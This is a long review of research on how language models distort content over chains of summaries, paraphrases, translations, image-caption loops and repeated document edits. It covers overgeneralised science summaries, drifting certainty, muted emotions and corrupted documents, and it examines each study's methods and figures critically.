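Readers can notice a missing figure more easily than a wrong one. Someone who needs to know how many jobs the library project will create can see that the final version gives no number and look for it elsewhere, but has no reason to check the invented start date of January 2024.

The misplaced 40% is worse because the source does contain that number, but as the size of a single past overrun, and "up to 40%" presents it as the maximum overrun for the libraries. An official who therefore set aside a 40% reserve would be relying on a limit that nobody had proposed.

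The checklist counts this 40% as retained, so the 34% retention rate probably overstates how much of the article came through intact. Measuring the overstatement would require sorting every surviving element in the 100 final texts as correct or altered.

Deleting a qualification can also turn a true statement into a false one. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) give an example in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, from a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The trial's original conclusion was that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarised this by calling the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. The summary omits the dose, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo, all of which restricted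 what the trial had shown.

### Overgeneralised summaries of science

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often this happens in a single summary. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, most of them based on 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and the rest on 100 full medical articles. They called a conclusion generalised if it described a whole group without a quantity such as "many" or "75%", stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They called all other conclusions restricted.

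Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. When simply asked to summarise the abstracts, the six newer models changed them as follows.

| Model | Summaries with a generalised conclusion | Restricted abstracts that became generalised (of 80) | Generalised abstracts that became restricted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 | 3 |
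| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 | 3 |

The raw counts exaggerate the imbalance between broadening and narrowing, because four times as many abstracts could be broadened as narrowed. ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of the abstracts that could be broadened and narrowed 15% of those that could be narrowed, which is still a strong tendency to broaden. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 17.5% and narrowed 15%, so it may have had hardly any such tendency, although the narrowing figure is based on three abstracts out of 20, too few to be sure.

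Most models generalised more when they were instructed not to introduce inaccuracies, and the odds of a generalised conclusion roughly doubled. The number of restricted abstracts that became generalised rose from 29 to 67 for DeepSeek but fell from 14 to 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, while the models' summaries had nearly five times the experts' odds of containing a generalised conclusion. This comparison covered 600 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported it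 as a finding about ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek from an analysis of 4,900 summaries. Journalists drop qualifications too, so a comparison with experts who write for other experts probably overstates how well people in general preserve them.

The definition of a generalised conclusion is broad. In the detailed results for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries in every condition equals the number that switched from past to present tense. A summary that turns "coffee did not increase" into "coffee does not increase" therefore counts as overgeneralised, even though many writers use the present tense for results as a matter of style. The more serious change, from a statement about a specific group to one about a whole category, was also common. GPT-4 Turbo made it in a quarter of its summaries with the plain prompt.

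*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret generalizations such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which leaves out how many patients benefit.

Keeping the hedges would not fully solve the problem, because a sentence can be tentative and still make a claim about far more people than the study covered. Peters and Chin-Yee note that overgeneralised summaries often contained words such as "suggests" or "may".

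### Tests on newer models

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied certainty separately from scope. They used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Models were asked either to paraphrase each sentence or to rewrite it for a general reader, with the findings as newspaper copy and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each rewrite with its source and judged which sounded more certain. It made each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and contradictory judgments counted as a tie.

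People find this judgement hard. The 129 volunteers who rated a sample of 240 pairs agreed only weakly with one another (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model's ratings were closer to the group average than a typical volunteer's. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models and tasks, but less useful for measuring exactly how many rewrites would mislead someone.

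Five smaller models changed the certainty of 38–64% of scientific sentences when they paraphrased them, and up to 75% when they wrote newspaper copy. Journalists' versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in 24% of cases, although the journalists worked under different conditions. The models changed certainty less often in radiology sentences, at 13–38%. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

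Larger models did not reliably do better, and changes in certainty went in both directions. In newspaper copy, Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty in 32% of cases and lowered it in 24%, while GPT-5.4 raised it in 15% and lowered it in 31%. But when paraphrasing radiology sentences, GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 16% of cases and lowered it in 3%. Testing a model on one kind of text could therefore give the wrong idea of whether it tends to raise or lower certainty in another.

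Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, which are closer to the library article. Among claims from academic abstracts that the judge could match to a claim in the new text, 15–25% changed in certainty. Increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers treat these results as preliminary because they did not check this version of the judge against human ratings.

Published research may show a trace of the same tendency. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that ten common hedging words, including "may" and "suggest", became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The drop is consistent with researchers using models to write or polish their abstracts, but researchers in a fast-growing field may instead have become bolder without help from models.

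### From one summary to a chain

Single-step rates can be used to forecast a chain if every later step is assumed to behave like the first. At the rates from the medical abstracts, the share of generalised conclusions would rise from 20% to 65% after one ChatGPT-4o summary, 76% after two and 80% after five. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would rise from 20% to 31%, 38% and 49%. ChatGPT-4o changes more at first but levels off sooner, so comparing the models after one summary exaggerates the difference that a longer chain would show.

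It is doubtful that findings from single-step studies apply to later steps in a chain, because after one summary the text is shorter, already in a model's style, and may have lost the details most at risk. Single-step studies also do not show whether a second model would restore a qualification that the first removed, or remove another.

Belem and colleagues tested how certainty changes by having models paraphrase their own output five times. For scientific sentences, nearly all the change came with the first paraphrase. For radiology sentences, the share that had become more certain than the source kept growing, and was 13 to 20 percentage points higher after the fifth paraphrase than after the first. The share that had become less certain barely changed. The researchers note that the radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, which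 gave the models more to remove, but they did not establish the cause.

Even there, the single-step rate was a poor guide to the total. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain in the first paraphrase. If each later paraphrase had affected 20% of the remaining sentences, 67% would have been more certain after five. The actual figure was 40%. Some sentences may have returned to their original level of certainty, but those that the first paraphrase left unchanged were probably also harder to distort, like the details of the library article that survived 20 retellings.

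## What kind of text do chains drift towards?

Tone and structure also changed in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains. In their other four studies, cautious and confident texts ended up about equally assertive, a discussion of opposing views often became a numbered list, and emotional posts became calmer.

### Moderate certainty

Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, each with a different degree of confidence, ranging from "speculative" for the link to "a biological certainty" for weight loss. They ran 100 chains from each text and scored the wording on a scale from 0 (highly hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain).

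The source texts scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 retellings, all ten averages were near 4.4 and within 0.60 points of each other. The four most cautious texts gained between 0.51 and 1.78 points, and the five most assertive lost between 1.29 and 2.60. The assertive texts still ended slightly higher, at about 4.5, compared with about 4.3 for the cautious ones.

The researchers report a 98.5% fall in the variance between the texts, which describes much the same change as the 87.5% fall in their range. The variance figure is larger because variance uses squared distances, so when every distance shrinks to an eighth, the variance shrinks to a sixty-fourth.

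The individual texts ended up close together, as did the averages. The averages for the two halves of the set finished 0.25 points apart, a gap reported as 0.45 standard deviations. One standard deviation was therefore about 0.56 points, so most final texts must have scored between roughly 3.3 and 5.5.

All ten texts were about one topic, sweeteners. Gemini may have settled on moderate wording because people usually write about sweeteners that way, and it might settle on much more confident wording for the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Ghafouri and Ferrara wanted to know whether expressed confidence tracks the evidence, but the evidence was the same for all ten texts. Testing this would require chains that start from a well-established claim and a baseless one, both written in the same tone.

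### Lost hedges and a moderate endpoint

The library chains quickly lost their hedges, which suggests rising certainty, while the assertive sweetener texts became less certain. Both results make sense if retelling removes words that mark confidence in either direction, such as "perhaps" and "undeniably", because cautious claims then become firmer and boastful ones milder. A count of hedges detects only the change in cautious claims.

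Two of the printed sweetener texts show that retellings do more than delete content. In the cautious source text, preferences "might simply shift elsewhere" and the outcome is uncertain. In the final version, later eating "typically" cancels out the calories saved, and the effect on weight loss is inconclusive. The final version sounds moderate overall, but it turns a vague possibility into a specific claim about what usually happens.

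The very assertive source says that sweeteners "dictate" weight loss beyond question. Its final version says only that people use them to help cut calories and manage their weight, which would be true even if sweeteners did not work. These two final texts could get similar scores for certainty and still leave readers with opposite impressions of sweeteners.

Even if a chain drifts towards moderate text, a particular claim can therefore still lose its hedge. The direction of change also depends on the source, so carefully qualified research would tend to become firmer and advertising milder. This may be why most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested on scientific and medical sentences raised certainty more often than they lowered it, although their study did not test that explanation.

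### Viewpoints become frameworks

For their third study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a text about how organisations should manage access to personal data. It presented three perspectives, which stressed the benefits of wide access, the risk of misuse, and public trust. They ended the text by stating that every approach has drawbacks.

The printed final version lists three trade-offs with headings such as "Trust vs. Effectiveness" and no longer presents them as views that people hold. The researchers measured this change with word lists and a judge model.

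| Measure | Source | After 100 retellings |
|---|---|---|
| Original perspectives detected, out of 3 | 3.0 | 0.91 |
| Texts acknowledging a trade-off | 100% | 59% |
| Numbered lists and similar structures | 0 | 1.13 |
| Framework terms per 100 words, such as "pillars" | 3.39 | 5.91 |
| Instructional terms per 100 words, such as "ensure" | 1.13 | 3.08 |
| Balancing terms per 100 words, such as "however" | 3.39 | 1.24 |
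| Judge's rating, from viewpoints (1) to framework (5) | 1.33 | 3.29 |
| Judge's rating of advocacy, from 1 to 5 | 1.04 | 1.88 |

Shortening alone could explain the rise in the scores for framework and instructional terms. The source has 177 words, so its scores correspond to six framework terms and two instructional ones. The printed final version has 61 words. At that length, the average final scores would correspond to about 3.6 framework terms and 1.9 instructional ones, no more than the source had. The new lists and the judge's ratings are better evidence that the structure changed.

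The fall to 0.91 perspectives also needs careful interpretation, because a perspective counted as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared, and a short paraphrase can easily include fewer. The printed version mentions pattern recognition, data misuse and transparency, so a reader could still recognise all three subjects.

Few chains ended near the average framework rating of 3.29. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.88. If the judge gave whole numbers, a spread that wide on a five-point scale means that at least 85% of the texts received a 1 or a 5. About half must have received a 5, and about a third or more a 1. In the judge's view, then, many chains turned the discussion into a framework, while a large minority kept presenting viewpoints.

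The same reasoning weakens the claim that advocacy stayed low. The average score stayed low, but the standard deviation of 1.46 means that at least one in eight final texts scored above the midpoint, so some chains apparently turned a neutral description into advice.

### Arguments that share a text

In the fourth study, Ghafouri and Ferrara tested whether persuasive arguments survive better than unpersuasive ones. They wrote four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, and four about hosting a controversial speaker at a university. Each set had one strong and one weak argument on each side.

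They based this classification on a 2007 study by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, which found that arguments work best when they raise considerations that people already have in mind. A model, rather than people, then rated the new arguments, and its ratings broadly confirmed the classification.

An argument's score was the share of its eight search terms that appeared in the text. When all four arguments shared a text, the strong ones averaged 0.25 after 100 retellings and the weak ones 0.14. When each argument had its own chain, the strong housing arguments led by only 0.04, and the weak campus arguments scored slightly higher than the strong ones. The researchers conclude that competition for space favours persuasive arguments.

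| Argument | Strength | Score in its own chain | Score when sharing a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech (campus) | Strong | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Physical safety (campus) | Strong | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Reputation (campus) | Weak | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Environment (housing) | Weak | 0.34 | 0.14 |

On average, weak arguments lost 15 percentage points when they shared a text, and strong ones lost 3. With only eight arguments to compare, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

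The search terms alone could have produced the campus pattern. Because some of those terms overlap, a text that only names the four considerations scores 0.25 for each strong argument and 0.125 for each weak one. The averages of 0.27, 0.29 and 0.15 are close to these values. If most of the shared texts shrank to a list of names, as the printed one did, the strong arguments scored higher because of their names. This would also explain the odd result that the free-speech argument did better alongside three competing arguments than alone.

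The study found no consistent political direction in the drift. Arguments for the two proposals averaged 0.19 and arguments against them averaged 0.20. There was no reliable difference for housing, and the opposing arguments averaged 0.009 higher for the campus speaker. Two issues are too few to rule out a political slant, and a slant would not show in a text that only names the arguments on both sides.

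### Muted emotions

In the fifth study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, ranging from a flat announcement to one with capital letters and "happy tears". A judge model rated their emotional intensity from 1 to 7.

| Post | Intensity at the start | After 100 retellings |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
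| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

All five posts became less intense, but they did not converge as the sweetener texts did. The range of intensity shrank by 42%, compared with 87.5% for the range of certainty in the sweetener texts, and the high-intensity post ended below the low-intensity one. When the researchers put all five posts in one text, its overall intensity ended at 2.03, close to the 2.24 average for the separate posts. They call this an "emotional thermostat", but the separate posts ended at levels from 1.06 to 3.65.

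By the final version, the most intense post has changed from a first-person outburst into a report that "the user" feels high excitement and significant anxiety. Because the message is now about someone else, it names the feelings without expressing them. The relay instruction may encourage this by presenting the text as information from an AI agent. A model told to pass on a friend's words in the friend's own voice might keep more of the feeling.

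A second experiment used posts about the same move, each expressing one of five emotions. After 100 retellings, the judge still identified the original emotion as the main one in 96% of the anxious posts, 94% of the angry ones and 89% of the joyful ones. Only 32% of the hopeful posts remained hopeful, and most became joyful. The judge classed 4% of the disgusted posts as disgust, 61% as hope and 33% as anxiety.

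Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that basic emotions survive better than complex ones, and they count disgust as complex because it involves moral judgement. But many psychologists, including Paul Ekman, treat disgust as basic. The content of the posts offers a simpler explanation. The disgust was about the old workplace, so a model that kept only the news of a job in Seattle would remove its cause. The anxiety was about the move, which any retelling would probably include. The study used only one post per emotion, so its results can't separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of its subject. Testing a post by someone disgusted by the new employer would help separate the two.

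Some of the "hope" may also be nearly neutral text, since the judge had no neutral option. The judge separately rated how positive each text was, on a scale where 4 is neutral. The paper gives two averages for the disgust posts after 100 retellings, 4.09 in one table and 4.93 in another. The disgust had largely gone by either figure, but the tone seems clearly positive only by the higher one.

### The final step for a human reader

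Anxiety remained after a hundred retellings between models, but it often disappeared when the model then wrote for a person. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that after this step, anxiety was still the main emotion in only 27% of the anxious posts, while 55% had become hopeful. Anger fell from 94% to 59%, and hope again mostly replaced it. Joy barely changed. The average rating of the anxious posts rose from 2.55, on the negative side of the scale, to 5.14, on the positive side. A manager who received one of these messages might not realise that the writer had been anxious.

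The library article hardly changed at the same step, so writing for a person does not alter every kind of text. The researchers suggest that Gemini's training to be helpful leads it to present bad feelings in an encouraging way. This is plausible, but besides changing the audience, the last instruction drops the relay instruction's request for "the important parts" and asks for "one version". Keeping the last instruction's wording but naming another AI agent as the recipient would show whether the word "human" makes the difference.

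### Content that people also tend to keep

Chains that soften emotions do not necessarily drop bad news. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on material from five earlier studies of people. They asked it to shorten each text, omitting information if necessary, and fed its output back until it had made three versions. They ran five such chains per study.

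ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people had. It was more likely to keep negative events, warnings of danger, information about social relationships, details that fit gender stereotypes, and events that defy biology, such as hairs turning into spiders. The advantage ranged from about 6 percentage points for stereotypes to 52 for warnings. In one story, a man who took an old woman's bag could have been helping her or stealing from her. ChatGPT mostly resolved ambiguous details like this one in a negative way.

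A model can keep a negative event while expressing less of the feeling about it. The printed library text, for example, lists delays and cost overruns in a calm tone but leaves out the 35 new jobs.

ChatGPT's biases only partly matched people's. In the earlier study of stereotypes, people at first favoured details that contradicted the stereotype, and favoured details that fit it only later in the chain. ChatGPT favoured the details that fit from the first summary. People had also remembered gossip and other social information equally well, while ChatGPT kept more of the gossip. Some of these differences may come from the task, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield compared their results with published ones and did not run new human chains under the same instruction.

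Ghafouri and Ferrara say that information in human chains typically degrades in one direction, whereas certainty in their language-model chains moved towards the middle from both sides. They ran no human chains to test this contrast, and Kalish and colleagues' experiments count against it, because human chains with different starting points all converged on the same rising line.

### Chains of pictures and captions

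Chains that alternate between pictures and words have drifted much further. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture from a written prompt and a second model, LLaVA, describe it. The description became the next prompt. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 varied prompts at each of seven temperatures, producing 700 chains.

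Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* describes a chain that began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed a man in a suit against newsprint, the 34th a classical library, and the last a luxurious sitting room with red sofas. Across all the chains, the final captions were about 0.85 to 0.87 from their starting points in cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). The original prompts, which the researchers had chosen to be as different as possible, were about 0.90 apart, so a final caption was almost as different from its starting point as two original prompts were from each other.

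The models determine far more of the output in this set-up than in a chain of news retellings, because neither model can copy its input. LLaVA could use at most 50 words to describe a whole picture, so the image generator had to invent everything the caption left out.

Hintze and colleagues sorted the final captions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. The number 12 depends partly on their sorting method, which divides any collection into groups, whether or not clear groups exist. They chose the number by looking for the point where adding groups stopped helping much. When they sorted the captions from each temperature separately, they mostly found between 15 and 20 groups, even though a part of the collection cannot contain more distinct motifs than the whole. Some groups are also very broad, such as the one for natural landscapes and animals.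 The pictures do show recurring scenes, but the phrase "nearly identical visuals" in the paper's abstract overstates how similar they are.

Milton reports that in runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched to another familiar scene several hundred rounds later. The researchers looked at only a few such runs, so they do not know whether some scenes last longer than others.

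In other experiments with pictures, chains settled quickly but could still lose their original content. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), successive pictures were mostly very similar from the second round onwards. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) started from photographs of six subjects, including trains and toilets. The toilet chains were the most stable by visual similarity, yet from the tenth round on, fewer than 40% of their pictures contained a toilet.

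### What makes an endpoint generic?

An endpoint is measurably generic if very different sources lead to it. The sweetener texts meet this test for how certain they sound, because almost none of their original differences in certainty remained. The emotional posts meet it only partly. For pictures, the most direct test would compare the distances between final captions with the distances between the original prompts, but Hintze and colleagues rely mainly on their groups and looking at the results.

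This kind of generic output can be strange. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes pictures that the image generator Midjourney returned, with small variations, for very different prompts that it apparently did not recognise. One picture, of a woman with a bird in place of a hat, is generic because it hardly depends on the prompt.

Calling an endpoint "model-preferred" also claims that the model would tend to produce such a text without any source. One could test this for the sweetener study by asking Gemini many times to write about sweeteners and scoring the results. Scores near 4.4 would suggest that the chains had reached the model's usual level, while scores well above or below 4.4 would point to the relay instruction as the cause of the endpoint. Ghafouri and Ferrara do not report this comparison. Hintze and colleagues describe their motifs as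 high-probability outputs of the models, but they infer this from the pictures' resemblance to stock photography and did not measure the probabilities.

### Training, instruction or judge?

Both groups of researchers attribute the drift to training. Ghafouri and Ferrara point to a learned tendency to favor concise text and avoid extreme claims. They expect similar results from other models, but they tested only one, so they could not compare different kinds of training.

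For pictures, Hintze and colleagues suspect that the training images contain too many tourist scenes and commercial photographs, and they propose testing this by training models on different collections. They also tried 16 pairings of four image generators with four captioning models, and the chains again ended in clusters of similar pictures. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the captions changed from step to step, while the choice of image generator explained only 0.2%. This suggests that what a caption mentions matters more than how the generator draws it.

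The kind of text a chain drifts towards depends on the instruction as well as the model. In the emotion study, most texts that had stayed anxious for 100 steps lost their anxiety when the same model received them with one new instruction. In the picture chains, the instruction asked for captions in "vivid, artistic terms", which could favour storms, cathedrals and dramatic light. A plain request to list the objects and their positions might have kept the prime minister in the picture for longer.

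The judge model cannot have caused the changes visible in the printed texts, such as the numbered trade-offs or the message about "the user", but it could have affected their measured size, especially for emotions. Asking people to classify a sample of the final disgust posts, with "neutral" as an option, would show how many really express hope.

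## What makes a chain distort faster or slower?

The choice of model has the best-documented effect on how fast a chain distorts a text, followed by the wording of the instruction. Higher temperature probably speeds up the loss of content when the model is supposed to keep everything, and translation chains are much more likely to distort a text with some languages than with others. Many of the direct comparisons used small, now-outdated models. But in a 2026 test of repeated document editing, much stronger models still damaged documents, even though the task required them to keep all the content.

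### A hundred rounds of translation

The experiments in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* translated English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts were 100 to 200 words long, with 150 each from book summaries, film scripts and 2024 BBC news articles. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, ran separate chains through French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese and Thai.

One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, Llama's version said a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock had come off it. After 50 rounds, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it, and the story included an explosion. By round 100, the compensation went to a small car. The first and last versions both have 25 words, so this chain replaced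 content instead of deleting it, unlike the library chains.

The researchers measured accuracy with FActScore, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each statement in the returned text with the original. This method catches inventions such as the explosion, but a version that kept only one true fact could still score well.

The researchers summarised each set of chains by the average rate at which its score fell. These are the rates for French and Thai, where a higher number means faster loss.

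| Texts | French, Llama | French, Mistral | Thai, Llama | Thai, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book summaries | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| News | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| Film scripts | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.039 |

The rates are useful for ranking the conditions, but not for calculating how many facts one round of translation destroys, because they can't be average losses per round over the whole chain. A score that starts at 1 can lose at most 0.010 per round on average over 100 rounds, and at 0.040 per round it would reach zero after 25.

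Mistral lost accuracy faster than Llama in all 18 combinations of language and text type, and both models lost it fastest in Thai in all three collections.

The reason for the differences between languages is less clear. The researchers contrast Latin-script languages with the others, but Vietnamese, which uses Latin script, degraded faster than French, German or Dutch in every comparison. Mistral did worse with Vietnamese than with Chinese. The researchers also suggest that models distort more in languages that were rare in their training data. This fits the Vietnamese results better, but they did not test it. If it is correct, the gap between Thai and French should shrink in models trained on more Thai.

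### Mixing models and languages

The researchers then used both Llama and Mistral in the same chains on the news articles, choosing one of them at random for each translation. In Thai, the mixed chains had a loss rate of 0.035, between Llama's 0.018 and Mistral's 0.038. In French, the rate was 0.007, which the paper describes as slightly worse than either model alone, although it equals Mistral's rate to three decimal places.

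In both languages, the mixture was closer to the weaker model than to the midpoint between the two. A likely reason is that three quarters of the rounds used Mistral at least once, and Llama could not restore what Mistral had lost.

Chains that passed through several languages in each round lost nearly everything within ten rounds. The average score after ten rounds was 0.063 with French and Thai, and 0.054 with Chinese and German added. The researchers conclude that more languages speed up distortion. But ten rounds meant 30 translations with the smaller set of languages and 50 with the larger, so the loss per translation may have been no greater. Both scores were also close to their final level of 0.04, which left little room for a difference between them.

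Adding a third model, Gemma 2 9B, to the chains through French and Thai slightly slowed the loss, leaving a score of 0.075 after ten rounds. But when the models rephrased English articles, the three-model mixture had the steepest loss, followed by the mixture of Llama and Mistral. The number of models in a chain therefore doesn't by itself predict how steep the loss will be.

### Temperature

The researchers used Llama to translate 30 of the news articles into French and back at five temperature settings. At a temperature just above zero, accuracy dropped in the first two rounds and then held steady. At 1.0, the highest setting, accuracy fell fastest and was still falling at the end.

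The chain stops changing early at temperatures near zero because the model almost always picks the most probable next word, so the same input gives nearly the same output every time. Once a text comes back from French unchanged, later rounds will keep reproducing it. The stable text can still contain errors from the first round, and these can last forever.

One of the articles reported that the European football association UEFA had fined the English and Irish associations because fans booed the national anthems before a match. After 100 rounds at the lowest temperature, the text still mentioned the fines and the booing. At a temperature of 0.75, it described the anthems as offensive, and at 1.0 it mentioned only "incidents" before the match.

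This test used one small model and one language, which had some of the slowest losses, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The direction of the effect matches Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that lower temperature led to fewer overgeneralised summaries. Perez and colleagues' results suggest that the effect depends on how open the task is. Low temperature would also do little to preserve a detail that the model tends to leave out. If the most probable summary of the library article omits the 35 jobs, the model will omit them every time at a temperature of zero.

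### Asking for accuracy

The losses in the table occurred even though the models in the main translation experiment were instructed to preserve all the original meaning. In another test, with Llama and 30 news articles, the researchers compared this instruction with a simple request to translate and with a stricter version that also banned adding, omitting or modifying any detail. The texts stayed more accurate as the instructions became stricter.

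*The PIMMUR Principles* examined the same condition by repeating a rumour experiment that Liu and colleagues published in 2025. In the original, 15 agents passed a message along in their own words and were told to do so "as accurately as possible". The repeat kept this instruction in 100 chains, removed it in another 100, and asked for messages "as inaccurate as possible" in a third 100. GPT-3.5 played all the agents.

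Similarity to the source fell faster when the instruction did not ask for accuracy. The estimated difference was 0.011 per transmission, which would add up to about 0.16 over the whole chain, on a scale where identical texts score 1. This is a good test of the instruction's effect, because all three sets used the same 20 source texts and differed only in the instruction. But the similarity score cannot show whether the extra loss came from missing facts, wrong facts or looser wording.

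The researchers also found no significant difference between making no request and asking for inaccuracy (p = 0.079), and they treat this as a sign that the model naturally tends to distort. That reads too much into the result, because a non-significant difference does not show that two conditions are equal, and the estimate here was 0.044, four times that of the other comparison. Its implied standard error is also about ten times as large, although both comparisons used the same number of chains. The two tests may therefore have measured different things, such as the speed of the loss in one and the overall level of similarity in the other.

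The experiment suggests that when a reported chain stayed faithful under an instruction to be accurate, its fidelity may disappear without that instruction. *The PIMMUR Principles* calls such fidelity an artefact, which is reasonable when a study claims to show how people spread rumours. But the effect is useful to someone who uses models to pass on real information, because they can give the same instruction.

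Reports of unfaithful chains should be read with the same care, since an instruction such as Ghafouri and Ferrara's can invite omissions. Removing every mention of accuracy from the prompt does not reveal a natural rate of distortion either, because a request only to relay a message doesn't specify whether the reader wants an exact copy or the main point, and the model's output still depends on how it interprets the request.

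Instructions that favour a particular outcome are common in this field. As part of a wider review of social simulations, *The PIMMUR Principles* used six language models to check for such instructions in the prompts from studies of how information and misinformation spread. Only about a third of the studies with usable prompts passed. The models agreed only moderately with human judges, so the exact share is uncertain.

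### Repeated editing with newer models

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on a task that requires preserving all of a document's content. They asked each model to reorganise a document, then gave it the result in a separate session and asked it to reverse the change. For example, a model might split an organisation's accounts into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original document.

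The researchers chained ten of these round trips, making 20 edits in total. This closely resembles a retelling chain because the model sees only the current version of the document and has no memory of earlier sessions. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains real documents from 52 fields, including recipes, computer code, subtitles and music notation. Most documents have 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it does not need.

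For each field, software extracts and compares the contents of the original and returned documents. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a recipe lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg has no effect. This tests fidelity much better than general similarity does. Even the best of the standard alternatives tested, which included a rating by GPT 5.4, captured less than a quarter of the variation in these scores among documents of similar length.

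| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 61% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
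| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 61% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 80% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The best three models lost 25% on average, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. Python code was the exception, where 17 of the models scored at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored that high in only 11 of the 52 fields.

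Laban and colleagues found that drops of at least 10 points in one round trip caused about 80% of the total loss, although the averages suggest a smooth decline. Between these drops, the models often returned the document almost perfectly, so several good edits in a row give little assurance about the next one. About 45% of GPT 5.4's runs had no such drop.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while most of the loss in the best models came from content that was kept but wrong. Readers notice a missing figure more easily than a wrong one, so the best models' errors may be no easier to catch, even though their total loss is smaller.

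Short tests did not reliably predict the results of long ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, but Kimi finished 16 points ahead. Assuming that every round trip loses the same share of content as the first overstates the final damage, as it did with the radiology sentences. If GPT 5.4 had kept 94.3% of the remaining content in each round trip, it would have finished at 56 instead of 71.5.

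After 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7. The losses slowed but never stopped, whereas the library chains had nearly levelled off by step 20. This may be because a chain that shortens a text can settle on a few easily repeated facts, while these edits kept reorganising the whole document.

Laban and colleagues also varied the working conditions. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing unnecessary files raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. Letting it open files and run code lowered the score to 68.3, although the researchers note that they used only a basic set of tools. Edits that split, merged or sorted a whole document tended to cause more damage than local changes.

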